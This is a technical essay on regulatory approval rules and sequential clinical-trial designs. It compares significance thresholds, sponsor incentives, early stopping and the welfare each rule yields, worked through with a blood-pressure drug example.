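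This answers the earlier objection that maximising the lowest possible welfare means rejecting everything. If sponsors choose whether to run a trial, Tetenov's test deters those with bad drugs even in the worst case, and the regulator can still approve good drugs.

The argument supports having a significance level, but not necessarily 2.5%. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the right level at around 15% for an average phase 3 trial, which corresponds to a z-statistic of 1.04. With 190 patients per arm, lowering the threshold from 1.96 to 1.04 would raise the chance of approval from 37% to 72% for a drug that lowers blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg.

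The break-even level is sensitive to b, the amount a useless drug would earn its sponsor after approval, which nobody observes. At the calibrated trial cost of $12.3 million, the level is 27% if b is $46.3 million. If b is $802 million, which Adusumilli and Vemulapati take as the total value of approval, the level is 1.5%, and even the usual 2.5% test would not deter the sponsor from running a trial of a useless drug.

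Treating mistaken approvals as worse than mistaken rejections is a much less convincing defence of strict tests. Tetenov reports that if losses are proportional to the size of the effect, a one-sided 5% test is the best worst-case rule only for someone who considers mistaken approvals 102 times as bad as mistaken rejections. For someone who considers them 3 times as bad, the best rule is a 34% test.

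A regulator with a prior over potential sponsors should set the test level above c/b, because loosening the test slightly lets in a few barely harmful drugs but helps every good one. The best level approaches c/b as the share of potential proposals that are bad approaches 100%. A share that high seems more plausible for educational reforms, where anyone can think up many proposals, than for drugs that have already been through phase 2.

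The sponsor may also be unsure of the effect. Tetenov shows that with normal data the test still works if the sponsor's profit rises with the effect at a constant or decreasing rate, but can fail if a breakthrough is disproportionately profitable. In one example, the trial costs 0.5, and approval is worth 0 to the sponsor if the effect is −1, 1 if it is 0, and 10 if it is +1. A sponsor who thinks there is a 90% chance of −1 and a 10% chance of +1 expects a profit of 0.34 from running the trial, while the regulator expects a loss of 0.06.

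*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) treats a sponsor's decision to run a trial as evidence in itself. A sponsor runs a trial only if it believes the chance of approval is at least c/b. The chance that the drug is both useless and approved is at most α. So if the sponsor's beliefs are accurate, the share of approved drugs that are useless is at most α divided by c/b. With α at 2.5% and c/b at 15%, this limit is one in six.

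All of this assumes that the sponsor pays for the whole trial before seeing any data. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also relies on the cost of data collection to discourage useless drugs and p-hacking (searching for a significant result). Early stopping makes it cheaper to test a useless drug in the hope of approval. Wald's sequential test needed an average of 153 patients for such a drug, compared with 380 in the fixed trial, so a break-even level of 15% would fall to about 6%.

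### Authority and commitment

The regulator can also change who decides what. Henry and Ottaviani start from Wald's problem, in which one person pays for the research and makes the decision, and divide it between two. The drug is either good or bad. An "informer" (the sponsor) pays for research and gains a fixed amount from approval, while an "evaluator" (the regulator) gains if the drug is good and loses if it is bad. As a benchmark, they use a planner who controls everything and maximises the sum of both payoffs. They compare three arrangements, each with a rough parallel in American history:

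| Arrangement | Historical parallel | Approval standard | When the sponsor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | From 1905, a medical association's council could withhold its endorsement but not demand research | Lowest: the regulator is just willing to approve | Latest |
| The regulator can always ask for more data | The 1938 Act, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people | Highest | Earliest |
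| The regulator commits to a standard in advance | The 1962 amendments, passed after thalidomide | In between | In between |

The sponsor's costs explain the last column. A higher standard makes the trial longer and less promising, so the sponsor abandons it sooner when results are poor. The next table shows this for the blood-pressure drug, assuming a prior chance of 30% that the effect is 5 mmHg and 70% that it is zero, a cost of $41,000 per participant, a private benefit of $46.3 million and no discounting.

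| Probability that the drug works, needed for approval | Probability at which the sponsor gives up | Useless drugs among those approved | Good drugs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 6.6% | 10% | 16% |
| 97.5% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 21% |

If side effects make approving a useless drug as harmful as approving a good one is beneficial, the regulator is just willing to approve when the drug has a 50% chance of working. It does best by committing in advance to approve only when that chance reaches about 96%. Without this commitment, it would keep asking for more evidence, because the sponsor pays for the data. If the regulator lost nothing by waiting, it would never approve, and a sponsor who foresaw this would not start the trial. In Henry and Ottaviani's full model, discounting keeps the standard below certainty, but the regulator still demands more evidence than is in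 its own interest. Committing to a more lenient standard makes both sides better off.

Whether a regulator who commits does better than sponsor control depends on research costs and discounting. If research is free and nobody discounts the future, a regulator who commits gets full information and makes no mistakes, while sponsor control lets through too many bad drugs. If costs or discounting are high enough, sponsor control can do better. The sponsor gives up too early in every arrangement, but least so when the standard is low. A regulator who ignores the sponsor's profits may also approve too few drugs from the planner's point of view.

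That reversal depends on counting the sponsor's profits in welfare. Someone who cares only about patients should prefer the regulator to commit to a standard, since it can still commit to the low one if that is best for patients.

### Lowering the standard to keep a trial going

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator commits to one standard for the whole trial. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the regulator can do better if the standard depends on the results so far. The FDA cannot force a sponsor to continue a trial. When the sponsor is about to quit, the regulator loses nothing by offering an easier standard, provided that it would still want to approve a drug that met that standard.

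In the example above, a sponsor facing a 90% standard quits when the probability that the drug works falls to 6.6%. If the regulator then lowered the standard to 80%, the sponsor would continue until the probability fell to 5.4%, with about a 1.6% chance of reaching 80% first. The regulator's gain is small here, but it has no downside.

McClellan's best rule makes this adjustment continuously. The standard stays fixed until results are so poor that the sponsor would otherwise quit. The regulator then lowers it at each new low in the evidence, by just enough to keep the sponsor in the trial. The regulator never raises the standard again, even if results improve, and below a certain point lets the sponsor leave. To apply the rule, the regulator needs to know only the current evidence and its lowest point so far.

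Mistaken approvals are therefore more common after long trials, as they are for a single decision-maker with a normal prior. In McClellan's model, however, the increase comes entirely from the need to keep the sponsor willing to continue the trial. Small effects cannot explain it, because the model assumes the drug is either good or bad.

The sponsor may also know more about the drug than the regulator, for example from early laboratory work. If the regulator gave confident sponsors an easier standard, every sponsor would claim to be confident. McClellan's solution is a fast track with a penalty. A sponsor who claims high confidence gets a low standard at first, but if results fall below a set point, the standard jumps above its starting level. A sponsor with a doubtful drug expects to hit that point more often, so it finds the fast track less attractive.

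Subsidies can also keep a trial going. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), a developer runs a series of subsidised trials, and the regulator uses e-values to limit false approvals. E-values work like the gambler's fortune in the anytime-valid test.

### Requiring a minimum expected welfare

These remedies mostly require the regulator to know the sponsor's costs and profits, which it usually cannot verify. Adusumilli and Vemulapati point out that the law also often requires a regulator to treat all sponsors alike. They propose that the regulator set a condition on the trial design and commit to clearing any protocol whose expected welfare, calculated under a shared prior, is at least V₀. The sponsor can then choose whichever of these protocols it prefers. After the trial ends, the regulator approves the treatment if the posterior mean is at least zero.

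Let B be the sponsor's private benefit from approval, c the cost per unit of trial time, τ the time at which the trial stops and m_τ the posterior mean at that point. The sponsor's problem is to maximise

B × (probability of approval) − c × (average of τ)

subject to

average of max(m_τ, 0) ≥ V₀.

The maximum is the value of the final decision, as it was for the health service. A protocol that always stops at a posterior mean of zero has expected welfare of zero, so any positive V₀ rules it out. In the calibration, V₀ is the 1.19 units that a fixed 300-participant trial would deliver. The regulator could set V₀ higher or lower, depending on how it wants to divide the gains from better trials between patients and sponsors.

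To solve the problem, they replace the constraint with a price. For a given multiplier λ, the sponsor maximises the average of

B (if the drug wins approval) + λ × max(m_τ, 0) − cτ.

The multiplier λ is the payment per unit of expected welfare that would lead the sponsor to choose the required design voluntarily. If λ is zero, the sponsor stops the trial as soon as the regulator would approve the treatment. The larger λ is relative to B, the more the sponsor behaves like the health service.

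A computer can find the right λ by trial and error:

1. Guess λ and find the best stopping rule by backward induction.
2. Calculate the expected welfare under that rule.
3. If it is below V₀, raise λ. If it is above, lower λ. Repeat until the two match.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati prove that the constraint can be replaced here with a weighted term in the objective. This does not always work, because some combinations of profit and welfare may not be best under any weight. It works here partly because the sponsor could choose at random between two protocols, so any mixture of their results is also attainable.

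### Why the approval boundary is closer to zero

The solution has two boundaries. The trial ends in approval when the posterior mean rises to b⁺(t) and in rejection when it falls to b⁻(t), which is always negative. Both move towards zero as the trial goes on, as in the single-decision-maker problem, but b⁺ is never further from zero than b⁻.

The earlier calculation of what 100 more participants are worth shows why. Suppose 100 participants have completed the trial and λ is $46.3 million per unit, the same as B. If the posterior mean is 1 or −1, there is a 16% chance that the next 100 will reverse the decision:

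| Posterior mean now | Value of better decisions, at price λ | Change in expected private benefit | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3.8 million | −$7.3 million | −$4.1 million | −$7.6 million |
| −1 | +$3.8 million | +$7.3 million | −$4.1 million | +$7.0 million |

The health service would have been nearly indifferent between stopping and continuing at a posterior mean of either 1 or −1. The sponsor wants to stop at 1 because it can get approval, but at −1 it has much to gain and little to lose by continuing.

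The approval boundary also reaches exactly zero at a finite time. The proof compares a posterior mean of zero with one of −2B/λ. Counting welfare as |m|/2 instead of max(m, 0) makes the proof easier to follow. The two differ by m/2, whose expected value is the same under any stopping rule, so the best rule does not change.

1. Stopping at zero brings approval and is worth B. Stopping at −2B/λ brings rejection and is worth λ × (2B/λ)/2, which is also B.
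2. Now suppose the trial continues. A rise of x from zero is as likely as a fall of x from −2B/λ, and each leads to a value of B + λx/2.
3. A fall of y from zero leads to rejection, worth λy/2. An equally likely rise of y from −2B/λ leads to a value of B − λy/2, which is larger as long as y is less than B/λ.
4. Continuing is therefore worth no more at zero than at −2B/λ, provided that the trial never falls below −B/λ from zero.
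5. Eventually the rejection boundary rises to −B/λ, which guarantees that condition. By then −2B/λ is well inside the rejection region, where continuing is not worthwhile. It cannot be worthwhile at zero either, so the sponsor stops there and wins approval.

In the calibration, this happens at a trial time of about 1.75, or 530 participants. A fixed trial of that size would need an observed difference of about 2.6 mmHg. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold for the observed difference also falls over time, in proportion to 1/t, but it never reaches zero.

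From that point on, the trial can end only in rejection or in approval at a posterior mean of zero, and neither outcome adds to expected welfare. Enrolling more participants only gives the sponsor another chance at approval. Patients lose nothing on average, because the earlier part of the trial has already met the welfare requirement, but an ethics committee could reasonably object to enrolling people for this purpose. The regulator could end every trial at that point without reducing expected welfare, although some sponsors might then be less willing to start one.

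### Why only a fixed private benefit matters

A sponsor's profits usually depend partly on how well the drug works. Suppose the sponsor earns an extra γ for each unit of effect. This adds γ × max(m_τ, 0) to its objective. The added term has the same form as the welfare term, so the sponsor acts as if the multiplier were λ + γ. The boundaries may move, but they stay symmetric if B is zero. At a given λ, weighting mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections differently does not change the boundaries.

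The private benefit B is different because the sponsor gains it all at once when the posterior mean crosses zero. With λ held fixed, a larger B moves both boundaries down, making approval easier and rejection harder. But that design would no longer yield V₀, so λ must rise, which pushes the boundaries apart. Overall, the rejection boundary moves further from zero, and the approval boundary may move either way.

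### If the sponsor knows more than the regulator

The welfare requirement and the result about γ and error weights both depend on a common prior. A sponsor who privately knows that its drug does nothing can still submit a protocol that passes, because the regulator calculates expected welfare from the distribution for all similar drugs.

A sponsor whose drug has no effect would probably make money under this design. With a prior mean of zero, the drug is at least as likely to reach the approval boundary as the rejection boundary, because the approval boundary is at least as close. The sponsor therefore expects at least $23 million from approval at the calibrated private benefit. It would break even only if the trial averaged about 565 participants, more than three times the average over all drugs. Trials of useless drugs run longer than average, but probably not that much longer. Under the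 2.5% test, the same sponsor would expect $1.2 million from approval and spend $12.3 million on the trial.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest that the prior and the welfare requirement also help screen out undesirable sponsors. In this calibration, they seem to screen much less effectively than the rule they would replace. Approving a drug with no effect does no harm in the model, but the same incentive applies to slightly harmful drugs.

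This also weakens the case for estimating the prior from past trials. Those trials cover drugs that sponsors considered worth testing under the 1.96 rule. A more lenient rule would attract weaker candidates, making the old prior too optimistic. As Tetenov points out, the regulator cannot observe the proposals that its current policy deters. It could update the prior as new trials finished, but until then it would be approving drugs using the overly optimistic one.

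### If utility is not linear

Linear utility means that, for the regulator, the harm from a drug that raises blood pressure by 5 mmHg exactly offsets the benefit from one that lowers it by 5. A regulator who gives more weight to large harms than to equally large benefits would want a positive posterior mean before approving, especially early in the trial, when the effect is very uncertain.

Linearity means that the sponsor's profits rise steadily with the effect. Adusumilli and Vemulapati acknowledge that a breakthrough may be disproportionately profitable, and they expect this to strengthen the sponsor's bias and bring the approval boundary to zero even sooner. Tetenov's example of a sponsor who gambles on a 10% chance of success is consistent with this.

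### Holding the sponsor to the protocol

Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that the sponsor can fully commit to its design. Once the trial is under way, the sponsor has reasons to depart from that design in both directions.

Suppose the posterior mean is positive but below the approval boundary. The protocol requires the trial to continue, but the sponsor would rather stop and apply. If the regulator looks only at the data, it will approve, because approving is better than rejecting when the posterior mean is positive. A sponsor who expects this will ignore the boundary and stop as soon as the regulator would approve. To prevent that, the regulator has to refuse applications from trials that stopped too early, even when it believes the drug works. McClellan thinks a regulator like the FDA can commit to this because it deals with many drugs, and breaking the commitment once would affect how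 later sponsors behave.

Early in the trial, the sponsor is also tempted to quit before the posterior mean reaches the rejection boundary. The best design continues the trial partly because of the term λ × max(m_τ, 0), but the sponsor doesn't receive that amount. Near the boundary, it expects to lose money by continuing. The regulator can reject a drug whose sponsor quits, but the sponsor expected rejection anyway. If sponsors often quit early, some good drugs never reach patients, and actual welfare falls below V₀. The regulator would need penalties, subsidies or a McClellan-style concession to keep these trials going.

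A frequentist test can avoid much of this dependence on the sponsor's conduct. In the clinical-trial experiments in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, the regulator decides whether to approve a therapy and for which patients. Its tests keep the chance of any false approval at 2.5% whatever policy the sponsor follows at the interim analysis, so the regulator does not have to share the sponsor's prior or predict its choices. However, the tests do not guarantee that the sponsor will collect enough data to find the drugs that work.

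## How many observations a fixed trial wastes

A trial that stops early is more efficient only if its decisions are as good as those from the longer trial, since anyone could use fewer patients by planning a smaller trial. A fair comparison therefore holds the quality of the decision equal and counts the observations. Wald measured this quality by the two error rates, Adusumilli by the regret from choosing the wrong treatment, and Adusumilli and Vemulapati by expected welfare. The savings are around 40% to 60% in all three cases, but they are not directly comparable because each uses a different measure of quality, and the fixed trial in the 2026 comparison does not use the 1.96 threshold.

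*Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues, 2026) explains that unmatched designs are hard to compare because one may have more power than another only through a higher type I error rate. It proposes an index that combines power, type I error rate and sample size. The index divides the odds of a significant result when the drug works by the odds when it does not, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of participants, to get the contribution of each one. For the 380-patient blood-pressure trial, the ratio of odds is 351, so each patient multiplies it by about 1.016. The index leaves out how much patients gain or lose from the decision, which a welfare comparison measures.

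### Equal error rates

In Wald's case of a single average with σ = 1, the effect is either zero or δ. If both error rates are 5%, a fixed trial needs (1.645 + 1.645)²/δ², or 10.82/δ², observations.

In the sequential test, the statistician tracks the logarithm of the probability ratio. The trial ends when this reaches log 19, which is 2.94, or −2.94. Its average length follows from two facts:

1. If the effect is δ, each observation raises the log ratio by δ²/2 on average.
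2. The trial ends at 2.94 with probability 95% and at −2.94 with probability 5%, so the log ratio at the end averages 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65.

Dividing 2.65 by δ²/2 gives 5.30/δ² observations, 51% fewer than in the fixed trial. The same holds by symmetry if the effect is zero.

If the true effect is δ/2, the log ratio does not tend to rise or fall, and the trial ends only when the log ratio reaches one of the limits by chance. Each observation adds δ² to the variance of the log ratio, and the square of the log ratio is 2.94² when the trial ends. The trial therefore takes 8.67/δ² observations on average, only 20% fewer than the fixed trial.

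For the blood-pressure drug, with a target effect of 5 mmHg, the fixed trial uses 390 patients. The sequential trial uses an average of 191 if the true effect is zero or 5 mmHg, and 312 if it is 2.5 mmHg. Wald's test has no maximum sample size, so some trials run past 390 patients. In the continuous approximation, about 9% of trials do so if the effect is zero or 5 mmHg, and 27% if it is 2.5 mmHg.

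The saving also depends on how strict the error rates are. All sizes in this table are multiples of 1/δ²:

| Both error rates | Fixed size | Sequential average, effect 0 or δ | Saving | Sequential average, effect δ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.18 | 1.31 | 40% | 1.46 |
| 5% | 10.82 | 5.30 | 51% | 8.67 |
| 1% | 21.65 | 9.01 | 58% | 21.12 |
| 0.1% | 38.20 | 13.79 | 64% | 47.70 |

Sequential tests with stricter error rates save more observations when one of the two hypotheses is true, because an equally strict fixed trial collects much evidence that it rarely needs. They do worse when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. At a 0.1% error rate, the sequential test needs more observations on average than the fixed trial if the effect is δ/2, so it is a poor choice for a sponsor who expects effects of about that size.

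Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, report how an adapted version of Wald's test performed in 46 online experiments at the software company Atlassian. The median saving in observations over a fixed plan was 45.5%, close to the theoretical figure, but ten experiments used more observations than the fixed plan required, and the worst used 3.4 times as many. Only eight experiments ended because the change seemed to work, with a median saving of 63%. The other 38 ended at the lower boundary, with a median saving of 28%.

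These experiments were not a random sample, because their owners had chosen the sequential test. The true effects are also unknown, so the data show how many observations the test saved, but not whether its decisions were as accurate as a fixed test's.

### Equal regret

The 23% row of the table is close to the minimax-regret case. In that case, the least-favourable prior has only two possible effects, 1.5 mmHg in either direction, so Wald's calculation applies. Adusumilli finds that the best stopping rule needs 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed trial with the same regret from wrong decisions. With the earlier inputs, that is about 120 participants instead of 200. The 40% reduction does not depend on the cost of participants or the variance of outcomes, because the error rate does not depend on them.

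This comparison excludes the cost of the trial from regret and gives the average number of participants under the least-favourable prior. If the drug's effect is larger, most sequential trials end much sooner. If the effect is zero, the average rises to about 132 participants, still well below 200.

Regret can also include the benefit that patients in the trial miss. Adusumilli cites Colton (1963) as an early study of this problem. The set-up resembles Anscombe's model, but the doctor may stop the trial at any point.

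If waste is measured by the loss to patients, a long trial of a drug with no effect wastes nothing, because its patients do equally well on either treatment. The loss comes from continuing when one treatment is clearly better. With a patient horizon of 200,000, the best fixed trial for the blood-pressure drug had 866 pairs. If the effect is 5 mmHg, 866 patients each miss a benefit of 5 mmHg, a total of about 4,300. Wald's test with both error rates at 0.1% would need about 250 pairs on average. Its expected loss is about 2,200, including the loss from the small chance of choosing the wrong treatment for everyone else. This example favours Wald's test, which is designed here for an effect of exactly 5 mmHg, but the best Bayesian sequential rule also has a much smaller loss than the best fixed trial when the horizon is long.

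### Equal expected welfare

Adusumilli and Vemulapati ask how many participants a sponsor needs on average to match the expected welfare of a fixed 300-participant trial. They computed the sponsor's best stopping rule under the calibrated prior and simulated it a million times. The simulated trials used about 156 participants on average, so a fixed trial wastes about 144, or 48%. At $41,000 per participant, the saving is nearly $6 million. About 86% of the simulated trials ended before reaching 300 participants.

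The size of this saving depends on how much the sponsor gains from approval regardless of the drug's effect. If that private benefit is zero, the trial needs an average of 132 participants, 56% fewer than the fixed trial, and 90% of trials end before reaching 300 participants. This is the largest saving possible for the given prior and welfare, because a sponsor with no private benefit cares only about the cost. The main calibration needs 24 more participants on average because the sponsor continues trials with poor results in the hope of approval.

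In the unrealistic case where the whole $802 million is private benefit, sequential trials use more participants on average than the fixed trial. The median is only about 182 participants, and about 70% of trials end before the fixed size, but the rest run long enough to raise the average above it.

A regulator could instead keep the average trial at 300 participants and aim for better decisions, but this would raise expected welfare by only 3.2%, from 1.185 to 1.223 units.

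The sequential rule adds little welfare because the fixed trial already gets close to the maximum. Suppose the regulator knew every drug's true effect and approved exactly those with positive effects. With a prior mean of zero and standard deviation of 3.12, expected welfare would be 3.12/√(2π), or 1.245. The fixed trial delivers 95% of that, so no other design could add more than the remaining 5%. The sequential rule adds almost two thirds of that remainder.

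A fixed trial gets most of its value from its early participants. The first 150 add 1.134 units of value, and the next 150 add only 0.052. The later participants rarely change the decision except when the two treatments are nearly equal and little is at stake. A sequential rule can therefore skip many of them with little loss, while adding more participants in the hardest cases gains little.

### The fixed benchmark does not use 1.96

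The figure of 1.185 is for a regulator who approves the drug whenever the posterior mean is positive at the end of the fixed trial. Under a prior with mean zero, this means approving every drug that did better than the control, however small the difference. A regulator using the 1.96 rule would reject many of those drugs. The benchmark that Adusumilli and Vemulapati describe as a conventional trial is therefore conventional only in having a fixed size.

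It is easy to calculate expected welfare for any threshold. Let ρ be the prior variance, 9.7344, let t be the trial time, and suppose the regulator approves if z exceeds k. In trial-time units:

1. The observed difference d combines the true effect, with variance ρ, and noise, with variance 1/t. Before the trial, d is therefore normal with mean zero and variance ρ + 1/t.
2. Given d, the best estimate of the effect is d × ρ/(ρ + 1/t).
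3. The z-statistic is d√t, so the drug wins approval if d exceeds k/√t.
4. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, count its value when it exceeds a cutoff a, and zero otherwise. The average is s × φ(a/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

Here s is √(ρ + 1/t). Multiplying the average in step 4 by the factor in step 2 gives

expected welfare = ρ/√(ρ + 1/t) × φ(k/√(1 + ρt)).

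The threshold appears only inside φ, which is highest at zero. With this prior, k = 0 is therefore the best threshold at every sample size. The welfare lost by using 1.96 instead is largest in small trials:

| Participants | Welfare if k = 0 | Welfare if k = 1.96 | Loss from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.979 | 0.471 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.088 | 0.692 | 36% |
| 300 | 1.185 | 0.991 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.226 | 1.158 | 6% |

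With 300 participants, the 1.96 threshold reduces expected welfare from 1.185 to 0.991, or from 2.05 to 1.72 mmHg per future patient. The loss comes from drugs with z between 0 and 1.96, which make up 23% of drugs tested under this prior. Some are harmful, but their average benefit is 1.5 mmHg.

A fixed trial needs only about 53 participants to deliver expected welfare of 0.991 if the regulator approves whenever the posterior mean is positive. With the 1.96 threshold, a fixed trial needs about 1,500 participants to deliver 1.185. So a sponsor who switched from a conventional 300-participant trial to a design with the same expected welfare could save far more than 48% of the participants, but most of that saving would not come from stopping early.

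### Separating the two losses

The waste from a fixed size and the loss from the threshold are easier to see side by side:

| Design | The regulator approves if | Average participants | Expected welfare | In mmHg per future patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | z exceeds 1.96 | 300 | 0.991 | 1.72 |
| Fixed | the posterior mean is positive | 53 | 0.991 | 1.72 |
| Fixed | the posterior mean is positive | 300 | 1.185 | 2.05 |
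| Sequential | the posterior mean is zero or more | 156 | 1.185 | 2.05 |
| Sequential | the posterior mean is zero or more | 300 | 1.223 | 2.12 |
| Fixed | z exceeds 1.96 | 1,500 | 1.185 | 2.05 |
| Perfect information | the true effect is positive | – | 1.245 | 2.16 |

Changing the threshold while keeping 300 participants adds 0.194 units of welfare at no cost to the sponsor. Early stopping then reduces the number of participants needed by 144 without changing welfare. If the sponsor instead enrolls those participants in longer trials of the hard cases, welfare rises by a further 0.038 units, about a fifth of what the new threshold added.

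Adusumilli and Vemulapati conclude that companies bear most of the inefficiency of standard trials, because sequential designs would save them millions of dollars but add little to social welfare. That conclusion follows from their benchmark. In trials that actually use the 1.96 threshold, future patients also lose 0.194 units per trial under this prior. At the health service's earlier price of $46.3 million per unit, that loss is worth about $9 million, more than the sponsor's saving. This price is an assumption, and it would be much higher for a drug with many users.

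Early stopping can also leave the threshold loss unchanged. The three-look O'Brien-Fleming design described earlier has a final threshold of 2.00 and the same power at the target effect as the fixed trial. Regulators would therefore approve nearly the same drugs, and expected welfare would hardly change.

The loss from the 1.96 threshold depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 2.1 instead of 3.12, the 1.96 rule loses 30% of welfare in a 300-participant trial, and a threshold of k = 0 achieves the same welfare as that rule with about 45 participants. Adding drugs with no effect doesn't change these percentages. If half of all drugs had an effect of exactly zero, expected welfare would halve under either threshold, because approving or rejecting those drugs neither helps nor harms anyone in this model.

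That last assumption fails if the drug's extra price and side effects have to be subtracted from its benefit, as in the health service example. In a 300-participant trial, z = 1.96 corresponds to a posterior mean of 3.1 mmHg. If the extra price and side effects cancel a benefit of that size, 1.96 is the best threshold for this trial and causes no loss. A regulator who defends the threshold on these grounds would still need a lower one for cheap, safe drugs. The appropriate z would also change with the number of participants.

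### Stopping by one rule and approving by another

Choosing the stopping rule and the approval threshold separately can lead to very poor results. Sokolova and colleagues simulated trials with a yes-or-no outcome, in which 30% of control patients respond. They computed a Bayesian stopping rule by backward induction, assuming beforehand that all response rates were equally likely. The rule continues the trial only while another pair of patients is expected to improve the decision by more than the equivalent of 0.05 percentage points in the response rate.

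This rule sets its stopping points as if a positive posterior mean were enough for approval. In the simulations, however, Sokolova and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the posterior probability that the drug was better exceeded 97.5%. They also tested a calibrated version, whose stopping rule accounts for this requirement. Another design uses predictive probability, the chance that the trial will succeed if it continues to its planned end. It stops when that chance goes above 95% or below 5%.

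| Design | Patients per arm, no effect | Chance of success, no effect | Patients per arm, 25-point effect | Chance of success, 25-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 26 | 3% | 14 | 18% |
| Backward induction, calibrated | 37 | 14% | 24 | 70% |
| Predictive probability, ten looks | 42 | 4% | 48 | 93% |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 99.5 | 3% | 65 | 96% |
| Fixed size | 100 | 3% | 100 | 95% |

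Across the four simulated effects, the uncalibrated Bayesian rule uses an average of 14 to 26 patients per arm, compared with 42 to 100 for the three designs at the bottom of the table. But it detects a very large effect only 18% of the time, so most of the apparent saving comes from ending trials before they can succeed.

Suppose a fixed trial with 14 patients per arm tests a drug that raises the response rate from 30% to 55%. The drug group will have more responses than the control group about 88% of the time. A regulator who approved whenever the posterior mean effect was positive would therefore usually approve this drug, while one who required 97.5% certainty would usually turn it down because the trial has too little data to meet that standard.

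Calibration raises the design's power to 70% with still only 24 patients per arm, but it also raises the type I error rate to 14%. Lowering the assumed cost of patients to a fifth of its original value raises power to 81% with 29 patients per arm, but the type I error rate is still at least 12%. Sokolova and colleagues recommend this kind of design mainly where each patient is especially valuable, as in trials for rare diseases or children. For confirmatory trials, they consider group-sequential and predictive-probability designs better at keeping the type I error rate low.

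The predictive-probability design is the best evidence for early stopping in this table. It uses about half as many patients as the fixed trial if the effect is large, and fewer still if there is none, while its power is only two percentage points lower. However, its type I error rate is 4.3%, compared with 2.8% for the fixed trial, so the comparison is not quite equal.

### How much of the saving a few looks capture

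Most trials cannot check the results after every participant. According to lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre that teaches doctoral students in mathematics, a group-sequential design, which checks the results after each group of participants, can often still achieve most of the efficiency gain of a fully sequential one.

Under the calibrated prior, a single interim look can save a third of the participants in a fixed 300-participant trial, compared with the 56% possible with continuous checking. In this design, the trial stops after 120 participants if the posterior mean is at least 2.1 mmHg from zero in either direction, and otherwise continues to 360. About two thirds of trials stop at the look, so the average is 200 participants. If the treatment is approved when the posterior mean is positive, expected welfare is the same as in the fixed trial.

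Sequential designs that keep the usual error rates need a larger maximum sample size than a fixed trial, but the increase under O'Brien-Fleming stays small even with many looks. In the LTCC notes, which use a two-sided 5% level, O'Brien-Fleming with ten looks and 80% power needs a maximum 4% above the fixed size. Pocock's method with five looks and 90% power needs 20.7% more than the fixed size.

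The reasons a trial may stop early can matter more than the exact thresholds. Held and colleagues reanalysed 2,738 animal experiments in neuroscience and metabolism to estimate the effect of adding one interim look after two thirds of the data. They had only the final z-statistic for each experiment, but given a final value of z, the interim value is normal with mean z√(2/3) and variance 1/3, whatever the true effect. They could therefore simulate 10,000 interim results for each experiment without assuming effect sizes.

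The experiments used an average of 22.5 animals. Stopping only for success would have reduced the average to 21.1–21.5, depending on the method. Also stopping for futility, when the predicted chance of a significant final result was below 10%, would have reduced it to 17.6–18.4, with about half of the experiments stopping for futility. With Pocock's thresholds, the interim look would have saved about 13,500 animals, but the share of significant results would have fallen from 27.8% to 25.9%, and nobody knows how many of the lost results were real effects.

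Ho and Thomas show what happens when the looks become less frequent. They simulated online experiments with 80% power for a 10% improvement, adding data in daily batches of different sizes. The fixed experiments needed between 8,400 and 9,600 observations. The table gives the average saving from their sequential test:

| True improvement | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 | Batches of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
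| None | 36% | 34% | 19% |
| 5% | 20% | 16% | −3% |
| 10% | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| 15% | 46% | 46% | 27% |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 reduces the saving very little. With batches of 2,500, about a quarter of the fixed sample size, most of the saving disappears unless the improvement is large or absent. The test often crosses a boundary in the middle of a batch, but the experimenter can act only at the end of it. For an improvement of 5%, half of what the experiment was designed to detect, the sequential test uses slightly more observations than the fixed one. Delayed outcomes have a similar effect in drug trials.

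## Which treatments each rule approves

Two designs can have the same expected welfare and still approve different drugs. Expected welfare adds up gains and losses over all the drugs tested, so it does not show how many harmful drugs reach patients or how many good ones fail to reach them. We can easily calculate both numbers from a prior and a threshold.

### A thousand candidate drugs

Suppose 1,000 drugs are each tested in a trial with 300 participants. Their true effects follow the calibrated prior, which has mean zero and variance 9.7344 in trial-time units, so half of them are better than the control. The regulator either applies the 1.96 rule or approves a drug whenever its posterior mean is positive, which under this prior means whenever the drug did better than the control in the trial.

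| | 1.96 rule | Positive posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved | 275 | 500 |
| Harmful drugs approved | 1 | 49 |
| Average harm from those drugs (mmHg) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Helpful drugs rejected | 226 | 49 |
| Average benefit missed from those drugs (mmHg) | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The observed differences have a standard deviation of √(9.7344 + 1), or 3.28, so the chance of one exceeding 1.96 is 27.5%, which gives the first row. The 49s in the table come from the correlation between the true effect and the observed difference, which is 3.12/3.28, or 0.952. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, which is 9.9% here. These cases are split equally between harmful drugs that did well in the trial and helpful drugs that did badly.

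The 1.96 rule almost eliminates harmful approvals, but it rejects 45% of the helpful drugs. Lowering the threshold to zero would add 225 approvals, 177 of helpful drugs and 48 of harmful ones. The added benefit is about 7.6 times the added harm, so a regulator choosing between these two rules should choose 1.96 only if it weighs harm more than about 7.6 times as heavily as an equally large missed benefit.

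The mistakes also differ in size. Of the 49 harmful drugs approved because their posterior mean was positive, only about 4 are worse than the control by more than 2.5 mmHg. Of the 226 helpful drugs rejected under the 1.96 rule, about 70 would have lowered blood pressure by more than 2.5 mmHg.

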